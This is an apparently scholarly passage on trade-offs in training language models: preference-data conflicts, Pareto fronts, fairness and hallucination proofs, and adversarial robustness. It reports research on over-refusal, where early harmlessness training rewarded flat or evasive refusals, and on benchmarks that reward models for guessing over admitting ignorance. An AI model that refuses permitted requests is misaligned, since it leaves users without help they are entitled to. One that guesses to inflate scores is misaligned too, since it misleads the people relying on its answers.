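Here *d* measures how far training has shifted the model towards the more helpful response and away from the other, β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point, and *m* is a reward model's estimate of how much better the more helpful response does on the second trait. The model has to shift further to reach the same loss if *m* is positive, and less far if *m* is negative because the second trait favours the other response.

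For each setting, Tsoi and Dönmez trained five or six models, each with a different weight. They used a reward model called ArmoRM to score the answers to 400 prompts and compared each model with its starting model.

| Second trait | Dataset | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both traits improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.027 | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.067 | 0.91 | All |
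| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.202 | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | 0.226 | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Concision | HelpSteer | 0.774 | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.164 | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.181 | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.192 | 0.81 | None |

The HelpSteer results mostly followed the predictions. At a weight of 0.1, correctness rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. Concision traded off against helpfulness, with low-weight models giving shorter but less helpful answers and high-weight models giving longer, more helpful ones. The conflict rates for verbosity and concision add up to 1 because they come from the same labels with the direction reversed. The two measures gave different indications here, and the conflict rate was the better guide.

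Even concision did not always reduce helpfulness. At a weight of 0.4, the model's verbosity score fell from 0.420 to 0.343 while its helpfulness rose slightly, from 0.621 to 0.628. Tsoi and Dönmez apparently considered this gain too small to count. Models along a Pareto front can trade one trait against another and still beat their starting model on both.

The predictions failed for UltraFeedback. All three pairs had high correlations and moderate conflict rates, but no model improved on both traits. In the honesty and instruction-following settings, both scores fell at every weight, which a conflict between the two traits cannot alone explain.

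The answers had become very long and repetitive. Some UltraFeedback models averaged about 970 words per answer, and more than 95% of their answers repeated some sequence of four words or word pieces. Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same trained models, this time penalizing repetition and blocking repeated four-item sequences. The answers shrank by more than half, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 in all three UltraFeedback settings. The same method shortened the HelpSteer answers by about half but changed their average scores by less than 0.01.

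For a fair comparison, the repetition control was also applied to the starting model. The honesty models scored 0.544 to 0.554 on helpfulness, compared with 0.442 for the starting model, and 0.548 to 0.553 on honesty, compared with 0.535. Average scores for instruction-following, and for complexity and verbosity in HelpSteer, also rose with helpfulness at every weight. Truthfulness still fell, from 0.595 to between 0.543 and 0.574. With repetition controlled, the measures correctly predicted the direction of change for honesty and instruction-following but not for truthfulness.

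It is still unclear how much of the original loss was real. Repetition control changed the wording and content of the answers as well as their length, and ArmoRM scored both versions. The new answers may have been better, or ArmoRM may just penalize repetition. An independent judge could help separate these explanations. The study also trained only one model per weight, all with 7 billion parameters, and relied on ArmoRM, whose own training data included both datasets. Only one setting had a conflict rate above 0.23, so the results don't show where between 0.23 and 0.77 a trade-off becomes likely.

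### How conflicting pairs affect training

Conflicting labels can create a loss of their own. In the simplest way of training for two traits with DPO, the developer adds the two losses with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. For a conflicting pair, the total is

−*w* log σ(β*d*) − (1 − *w*) log σ(−β*d*),

where *d* is now the shift towards the response that the first trait favours. The minimum is where σ(β*d*) = *w*. At equal weights that means *d* = 0, so the pair trains the model to keep the relative probability of the two responses as it was. The model learns nothing about how to do better on both traits.

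Li and colleagues measured the effect of conflicting pairs by training on equally large sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. As the share rose, the best trade-offs attained between the traits got worse. At 90%, a method that trains one model per trait and averages their weights produced results close to those of the model before preference training. Because the traits, the model and the amount of data stayed the same, much of the loss in the high-conflict runs was an artifact of which pairs the team used.

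Discarding the conflicting pairs only partly solves the problem. In the same experiments, the fronts from low-conflict data covered a narrower range, so developers had less control over the balance. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) compared training with and without conflicting pairs and concluded that conflicting pairs can provide useful supervision. Discarding them may also leave few pairs when there are many traits. *STAGE* (2026) tried keeping only pairs in which the preferred response was at least as good on all 15 traits. The filter left fewer than 2,000 training examples from 20,000 prompts with 16 responses each.

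Some training methods handle conflicting labels much better than others. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared several on data in which the labels for helpfulness and honesty disagreed in every example. Training for both through a single output head cut helpfulness from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. MODPO raised helpfulness to 0.61 and honesty to 0.34, so both traits could improve despite the conflicting labels.

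### Looking for a better response outside the pair

Labels compare only the two responses in a pair. Suppose one response scores 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and the other scores 3 and 8. The labels conflict, but a third response might score 9 on both. In safety data, the label marks the safer of the two responses, and often neither is acceptable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used an AI model to check PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the BeaverTails family, and classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe.

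Li and colleagues automated the search for better responses. For each conflicting pair, their models wrote new answers that balanced the two traits in different proportions, then reviewed the answers for flaws and rewrote them. They kept a rewrite only if it outscored both original responses on every trait and on several weighted mixtures of the traits. They found such a response for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails samples and 369 of 582 from HelpSteer. Training on these responses moved the Pareto front outwards on both datasets.

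However, the models the team had trained for the task also did the scoring. When outside reward models scored the responses, the HelpSteer rewrites still beat the originals on average for both correctness and verbosity. The BeaverTails rewrites were much more harmless than even the safer originals, but on average 0.4 points less helpful than the more helpful originals. In one case, a user asked what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The rewrite added an opening sentence about the right to make reproductive choices without government interference, then repeated the original answer, including its proposals for preventing those births. A model that scores its own rewrites may give higher scores to changes like this.

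Independent raters should therefore score the rewrites for both traits. If they find that a new response meets both targets, the labels on the original pair are no longer evidence of a conflict for that request. Failing to find such a response, like a failed training run, is weaker evidence. Even a good response to every request would show only that the definitions are compatible, not that a model of a given size can learn to produce such responses reliably.

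### Refusals and helpfulness

In the early harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, a flat refusal was the easiest way to score well. The data lacked responses from what they called a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Collecting more comparisons between harmful answers and refusals would not have taught a model to do this.

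Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model to generate the missing responses. A model trained only for helpfulness answered prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour, criticised its answers against written principles and revised them. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers, then used RL with human preferences for helpfulness and AI preferences for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the resulting models were less harmful than models trained on human labels for both traits, and they were almost never evasive.

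The measured trade-off also depended on how people scored the answers. A reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness gave the revisions lower scores than the original answers, even as their harmlessness scores rose. For the final comparisons, the team told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Under these instructions, the gap in harmlessness between models trained for helpfulness alone and models trained for both traits was much smaller than in the earlier study. The team attributed the change to the new instructions, although it had also used different workers.

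At OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, changed the reward so that a model could earn credit for a partial answer. Their earlier method rewarded a model for correctly choosing whether to refuse. The new reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, each between 0 and 1. With invented scores, a dangerous but complete answer (*h* = 1, *s* = 0) earns 0, a bare refusal (*h* = 0.1, *s* = 1) earns 0.1, and a safe partial answer (*h* = 0.6, *s* = 1) earns 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative.

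The team trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new reward was safer on dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers, its helpfulness scores were slightly higher for benign and dual-use requests and more than a point higher, on a four-point scale, for malicious ones. It was slightly less safe in one category, malicious requests about illegal activity.

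People who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model did at least as well on both traits, so the refusal-trained model's lower helpfulness came largely from how it was trained, not from a conflict between the traits. OpenAI used the new method for GPT-5, which was also safer and more helpful than the refusal-trained o3, but those two models differed in many other ways.

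The large gain on malicious requests comes partly from the scoring rules. A bare refusal scores 1 for helpfulness, safety education scores 2, and a concrete, appropriate alternative scores 3. A model can therefore gain one or two points without giving malicious users anything they asked for.

### Requests with and without a good joint answer

The dual-use results are more informative because many of these requests have an answer that is both safe and useful. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. When a model's answers to the benign and dual-use versions were both safe, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less useful on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the lost usefulness came from unsafe answers, which scored zero, rather than from overly cautious safe answers.

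Across 20 models, an AI grader judged 58.1% of high-level answers to the original dual-use request unsafe, compared with 18.7% of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. Giving a high-level answer was therefore a poor way to satisfy both traits. The grader was less reliable on dual-use requests than on the others, and its harm ratings differed from people's by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

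For some dual-use requests, a safe answer is still less useful to legitimate users. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered safety standards and a checklist for suppliers. That helps a professional planning a display, but less than the figures would. The request doesn't show who is asking, so the model can't give the figures only to professionals.

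| Request | Response that serves both traits | Do the traits conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but sounds dangerous | A full answer | No |
| Dual-use | A limited answer, or help with a safer version of the task | Only if the helpfulness target requires details that could enable harm |
| Clearly malicious | A refusal with reasons and alternatives | Yes, if helpfulness means doing what the user asks; no, if indirect help is enough |

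The mix of requests in a test sets a limit on the combined scores. If a share *q* of the requests are malicious, and the best harmless response to them scores *h* for helpfulness, then a completely harmless model can average at most

1 − *q*(1 − *h*).

If 30% of requests are malicious and indirect help earns no credit, a completely harmless model can score at most 0.70 on helpfulness. If a good refusal earns half marks, that limit rises to 0.85. No model, whatever its size, can meet a helpfulness target above the limit and remain completely harmless. If a harmless model scores 0.60 when the limit is 0.85, the malicious requests cannot account for the 0.25 gap.

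## Proofs that two traits conflict, and what they assume

A proof that two traits conflict, like the limit of 1 − *q*(1 − *h*) on a harmless model's helpfulness, shows that no training recipe can avoid the conflict, including recipes nobody has tried. But it applies only to the traits as defined in the proof, and only where its assumptions hold, so anyone applying it to a real model has to check both. This check gives different results for well-known proofs about fairness, hallucination and the robustness of image classifiers.

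### Fairness between groups with different base rates

Some US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that if one group reoffends more often than another, a tool whose ratings are equally reliable for both must have unequal error rates.

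The proof uses four quantities for each group. The base rate *p* is the share of people who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool gives a high-risk rating to (1 − FNR)*pN* of them. It gives the same rating to FPR(1 − *p*)*N* of the non-reoffenders. Among people with a high-risk rating, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV non-reoffenders for every reoffender, so

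FPR(1 − *p*)*N* = (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*pN*.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
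| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to receive a high-risk rating as one in the other group, although the rating is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. At those base rates, a tool with equal positive predictive value (PPV) and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. A designer could equalise the false positive rates instead, but at equal PPV the tool would then miss a larger share of Black reoffenders. If it flagged 80% of white reoffenders, it would flag only 49% of Black reoffenders.

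Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They required calibration within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If reoffenders score *y* on average and non-reoffenders score *x*, then in each group

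*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*.

If *x* is 0.1, *y* must be 0.9 at a base rate of 0.5 but 0.6 at a base rate of 0.2. Groups with different base rates can have the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

The conflict therefore disappears if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect. For high-risk and low-risk ratings, a PPV of 1 is enough, because the tool then has no false positives in either group. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if the data nearly fit one of the two exceptions. Their result holds however the scores are produced, including by human judgement.

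The Broward County data fit neither exception, so the conflict was real for those defendants. The weakest assumption is that the recorded label measures actual offending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rates differ by more than actual offending does. The arithmetic still holds for the recorded outcomes, but better records might reduce the conflict.

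The same formula applies to a language model that screens requests for harm in two languages. If harmful requests are more common in one language, the model can't have both equally reliable warnings and equal error rates across the two languages, unless it never flags a harmless request.

### Calibration and hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model that fits its training text well must produce some hallucinations, even if that text contains no errors. Their proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, which a model can't infer if they aren't in its training data. For simplicity, they assumed that each document contains at most one such fact and that the model writes without a prompt.

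The proof starts with an estimate of how often new text will contain a fact that was missing from the training data. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and was published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, roughly 20% of the facts in fresh text from the same sources will be new to the model.

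The proof also requires a particular kind of calibration. If we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group must make up the same share of real text as of the model's output. A model that only repeated its training facts would not be calibrated in this way, because those facts would make up all of its output but only 80% of real text. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that were not in its training data. The model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

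With probability at least 99% over possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300*F*/*H* − 7/√*n*,

where *M* is the share of facts seen once, *F* the number of true facts, *H* the number of possible false ones and *n* the number of training documents. The formula also assumes that no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the average one. With a million documents, *M* at 0.2 and a million falsehoods for every fact, the minimum is about 0.19 minus the miscalibration.

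For birthdays, this formula is useless. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the term 300*F*/*H* is 0.82 on its own. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a tighter version that also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know":

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the miscalibration. With *s* at 0.2, *E* at 364 and 100 million examples, the minimum error rate is 0.18 − δ. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is close to *s*, so this minimum cannot be raised much.

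Miao and Kearns (2025) found in simulations that hallucination rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen once (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*). They then deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that counts from the training data can be used to estimate hallucination only if the model is well enough calibrated.

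### How abstaining escapes the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. A more useful model answers the questions it has seen and abstains on the rest. Real text would contain answers to many of the questions it abstains on, so the model's δ is about equal to *s*, and the minimum error rate falls to about zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the training loss. Later training need not keep δ small, and GPT-4 became less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after RL.

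In the theorem, calibration means matching the statistics of the training text, whereas calibration in the ordinary sense concerns a model's stated confidence. A model that admits ignorance whenever it is unsure can have excellent calibration in the ordinary sense while departing from those statistics. The proof therefore establishes a conflict between imitating text and avoiding falsehoods, but not between honest confidence and accuracy.

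The proof also doesn't explain many hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to invent citations, because most published articles appear several times in a large body of text, in reference lists and on authors' web pages. They also found none for arithmetic errors, because a model can learn the rule. Limited capacity may cause both kinds of error, and a larger network or a database might prevent them.

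The 2023 proof uses "false" in a special sense. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a statement counts as a fact in the proof only if it belongs to the source of the training text. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

Kalai and colleagues also prove a limit on accuracy that comes from the type of model. A trigram model predicts each word using only the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of" both times, so the model must give "her mind" the same probability in each case. However it is trained, its error rate across the two sentences is at least one half. This limit is intrinsic to trigram models and doesn't apply to a model that can use the whole sentence.

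### How grading rewards guessing

Abstaining is possible, but most tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

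They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *c* of being right then earns, on average,

*c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 3 points on average.

Stating the threshold also removes a trade-off. If the penalty for errors is hidden, a cautious model does better when the penalty is high and a bold one does better when it is low, so no imperfect model is best at every penalty. When the question gives the threshold, a single model can adapt to it. The missing information caused the conflict, as it did for the agent that could not see which users had permission to delete an account.

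Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, counts guesses separately. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 0.5. The published scores imply these approximate results for two leading models in late 2026:

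| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 has higher accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher once errors lose points. With a penalty of 9 points per error, the same answers would give Gemini 4 Carbon a score above zero and Fable 5.1 a score far below zero, although either model might answer differently if the question stated the penalty.

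Hallucination rates also vary widely among other models, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. The rate leaves out correctly answered questions, so it mostly reflects how readily a model abstains, which developers can change. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly. Those two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how less guessing alone affects accuracy.

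Some grading has begun to reward avoiding hallucination as well as accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test 10% of the weight in the firm's main index and avoiding hallucination 5%. At Carbon's scores, one more guess would raise the index only if it had more than about a 58% chance of being right. If accuracy were the only measure, any guess with a chance of being right would help.

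### Accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

A tiny change to an image's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each one by up to a set amount. Training a classifier on altered images, called adversarial training, raises robust accuracy but often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a trade-off must occur in what they called "a fairly simple and natural setting".

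The proof uses an artificial dataset with two classes. Each example has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which indicates the correct class with probability *p*. It also has many weak features, noisy numbers that average η in one class and −η in the other. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and there are 900 weak features, with η equal to 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features then identifies the class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.2 can change that average from 0.1 to −0.1, so that the weak features indicate the wrong class. The same shift is too small to change the sign of the strong feature.

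After this attack, an example with a correct strong feature looks like an ordinary example of the other class with a misleading strong feature. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so a label that is right for one is wrong for the other. If it mislabels a share *e* of ordinary examples, its robust accuracy is at most

*ep*/(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 0.9, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary examples can be at most 9% accurate on attacked ones. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 90% accurate on both.

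The conflict depends on what counts as an attack. Stutz and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that the altered examples are not proper adversarial examples, because once the attacker has reversed the weak features, the example is typical of the other class and a classifier that changes its answer may be right. For photographs, the question is whether an equally small change can make a picture of a cat pass for an ordinary picture of a dog.

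Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances between images of different classes in four datasets. Even the closest pairs were much further apart than the distance an attacker can move an image in standard tests. Suppose the smallest distance between classes is 0.20 and an attacker can move an image by up to 0.03. The altered image is still within 0.03 of the original and at least 0.17 from any image of another class, so a classifier that copies the label of the nearest original image will be right. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off in these image tasks is "not intrinsic".

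Very similar images of different classes may exist outside the datasets, so Yang and colleagues say that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on every possible image. They expect such pairs to be too rare to matter much on the test sets. The nearest-image rule uses the correct labels of all the images, including the test images. It proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that a network of a given size can learn one from the training images alone.

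A shortage of training data can explain why adversarial training still lowers accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studied a curve-fitting problem in which robust training gave worse predictions than standard training when there were few examples. The gap shrank as the training set grew. A follow-up by Raghunathan and colleagues, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), examined robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled data. A standard model first learns from the labelled examples and labels the rest. A second model then undergoes robust training on both sets.

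For linear regression, they proved that this method achieves the best possible robust error without increasing the standard error. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it improved both measures over ordinary adversarial training at every training-set size. Much of the loss from adversarial training therefore came from having too little data. But a method can beat adversarial training on ordinary images and still do worse than a standard classifier, so these results don't show that the gap closed completely.

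The gap persists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the remaining difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise to new images, and stresses the amount of training data. It measures a guaranteed minimum of robust accuracy because the exact figure is usually too hard to compute. No one has yet proved that natural images force a trade-off at commonly used attack sizes, but no known method reliably removes the trade-off.

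### Are safety–capability dials inevitable?

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a broader, informal argument that any plan for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have "dials" that trade safety against capability. Testing a system before release takes staff and computing power that could go into a stronger one. Requiring people to understand and approve the system's plans slows it down. It can do less without money or full internet access, and obeying laws and social norms rules out some effective actions. Byrnes didn't think having a dial was enough reason to reject a plan. He thought it was better to ask how much capability a plan gives up for safety, and whether a safe system could still do useful work such as research on AI safety.

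Part of this argument can be put as a theorem. Let *A* be the set of actions open to a system, *S* the smaller set that a safety rule permits, and *f* a measure of success at the task. Then

max over *S* of *f* ≤ max over *A* of *f*.

Restricting a system to safe actions can't improve its best possible result, but it doesn't worsen that result if the best action is already safe. For example, a system that has to multiply two numbers does no worse without access to a bank account. A proof that the restriction causes a real loss therefore has to show that the best action for the particular task is unsafe.

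The inequality also compares the best possible results, and real systems fall short of those. A restriction can therefore improve a real system's results, for example by preventing a serious mistake. Byrnes accepts that some testing makes a system more capable, and expects a trade-off only when testing goes further than that.

Most of these dials control how people build or use a model, so they provide little evidence about conflicts inside one. For example, the same network can run with or without internet access, and its failures offline don't show that safety training harms its reasoning. Obeying the law comes closer to conflicting with capability by definition. If "capability" includes results that only illegal actions can achieve, no recipe can make a law-abiding system fully capable.

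A tradeoff between two traits can also remain after a particular conflict between them disappears. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks a day on its own and 80 when a person approves each plan. Better training of the same network raises those figures to 150 and 120. Approval still reduces output by a fifth, but the supervised agent now meets a target of 100 tasks a day that once seemed to require giving up supervision.

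## Estimating the Pareto front

When no proof settles whether two traits conflict, an investigator can train models that strike different balances between them and see how far the scores reach. The best of these models form an attained front, and any of them that meets both targets refutes the claim of conflict. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of weights, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and train a model at each one.
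2. Score every model on both traits, using the same questions.
3. Remove each model that another one dominates.
4. Score the remaining models again on fresh questions.

### Training at a chosen balance

The usual way to set the balance is a weighted sum, also called scalarisation because it turns several rewards into a single number. If *J*₁ and *J*₂ are a model's average rewards for the two traits, training looks for the model that maximises

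*wJ*₁ + (1 − *w*)*J*₂ − β × KL.

Here *w* sets the balance between the traits and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. A strong penalty keeps every model near its starting point, which alone may make the attained front fall short of the true one.

Even with equal weights, a reward that varies ten times as much as the other will dominate the sum. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) used a fixed weighted sum to train the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL to be funny and to write long answers. The answers got longer, but humour barely improved. Evenly spaced weights can also produce models that bunch together on the front, leaving gaps that take extra runs to fill. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to spread the models more evenly.

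The alternative is to maximise one trait subject to a floor on the other:

maximise *J*₁ subject to *J*₂ ≥ *b*.

Raising *b* in steps traces out a front. The investigator can test the claimed conflict by setting *b* to the target for one trait and checking whether the other reaches its own target. *Safe RLHF* used this approach, maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm. Training maximises *J*₁ + λ(*J*₂ − *b*), raising λ while *J*₂ is below *b* and lowering it once *J*₂ is above *b*.

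A low floor creates little incentive to improve the constrained trait. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, applied Safe RLHF to a version of Mistral-7B that already nearly met the safety limit. Helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02 on their reward model's scale, while harmlessness rose only from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that λ, the weight on the safety constraint, fell too quickly for harmlessness to improve. A higher floor might have produced a much safer model, so the small gain is not evidence of a conflict.

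### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose three models have these scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | *w* |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* |
| R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the front. But either *w* or 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so no weight selects R. A weighted sum misses points like R wherever the front bends inwards, as *One Model for All* (2026) and *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) point out.

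A floor of 0.3 on harmlessness rules out P and leaves R as the most helpful model. Training with λ may still miss R, because at any fixed λ the objective is again a weighted sum. Another option is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With equal weights and an ideal score of 1 on both traits, this method selects R, because R falls short by only 0.6 on each trait, while P and Q each fall short by 1 on one trait.

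However, the developer may not need R. Tossing a coin for each request to choose between P and Q gives an average of 0.5 on each trait, which is higher than R's scores. Changing the odds can produce any point on the straight line between two models' scores. For traits measured as averages over requests, maximizing a weighted sum therefore misses only models that some random mixture can match or beat.

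That reasoning fails for some other measures. If the measure is the share of answers that are *both* helpful and harmless, P and Q score zero, and so does any mixture of them, while R could score up to 0.4. The reward that Yuan and colleagues used for safe completions, helpfulness multiplied by safety, works the same way. Choosing randomly between P and Q also does badly on worst-case measures, because a user who makes the same dangerous request five times has a 97% chance of reaching P at least once. It is also inconsistent, since the same question may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

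The mixture also needs both networks, so, like Alibaba's separate Qwen models, it can't be used to refute a claim about what a single model of a given size can do.

It is not clear how often the blind spot matters in practice. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* compared a weighted sum with a search method without the blind spot on reducing bias in a classifier. The two fronts were similar, although the weighted sum needed more weights to cover the same range.

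### Hypervolume

Hypervolume summarises a front in one number. For two traits, it is the area between a reference point and the front, which contains every pair of scores that at least one model matches or beats. For example, three models might score (0.9, 0.5), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.85), with the reference point at (0, 0). The first covers a rectangle with an area of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The second adds a strip 0.7 wide and 0.2 high, or 0.14, and the third adds a strip 0.4 wide and 0.15 high, or 0.06, so the hypervolume is 0.65.

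A single model at (0.8, 0.8) has a hypervolume of 0.64, slightly less than the three models together. Yet it is the only one of the four that meets a target of 0.75 on both traits. Moving the reference point to (0.3, 0.3) reverses the order, with 0.215 for the three models and 0.25 for the single one. Hypervolume can help compare training methods, but a claim of conflict depends on whether some model meets both targets.

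The choice of reference point therefore needs care. *Which Preferences to Train On?* places it slightly below the worst score any compared method obtained on each trait, so adding one very poor method increases every other method's hypervolume.

### Separate runs and averaged weights

Training a separate model at each weight is the most direct way to fill in a front, but it takes a lot of compute. *Which Preferences to Train On?* needed eleven runs and 102 GPU hours to cover helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama-2-7B.

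Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training only one model per trait and averaging the networks' weights:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂.

θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two trained networks. Each value of λ between 0 and 1 gives a new network of the original size, with no further training. The method assumes that the averaged network scores at least as well on each trait as the average of the two originals' scores, weighted in the same proportions. This is plausible when both networks started from the same pretrained model and stayed close to it, but it does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

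In Rame and colleagues' tests with LLaMA-7B, averaged networks did about as well as separate runs. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The area was 0.367 with averaging and 0.340 with separate runs for news summaries, and 1.176 and 1.186 for summaries of Reddit posts.

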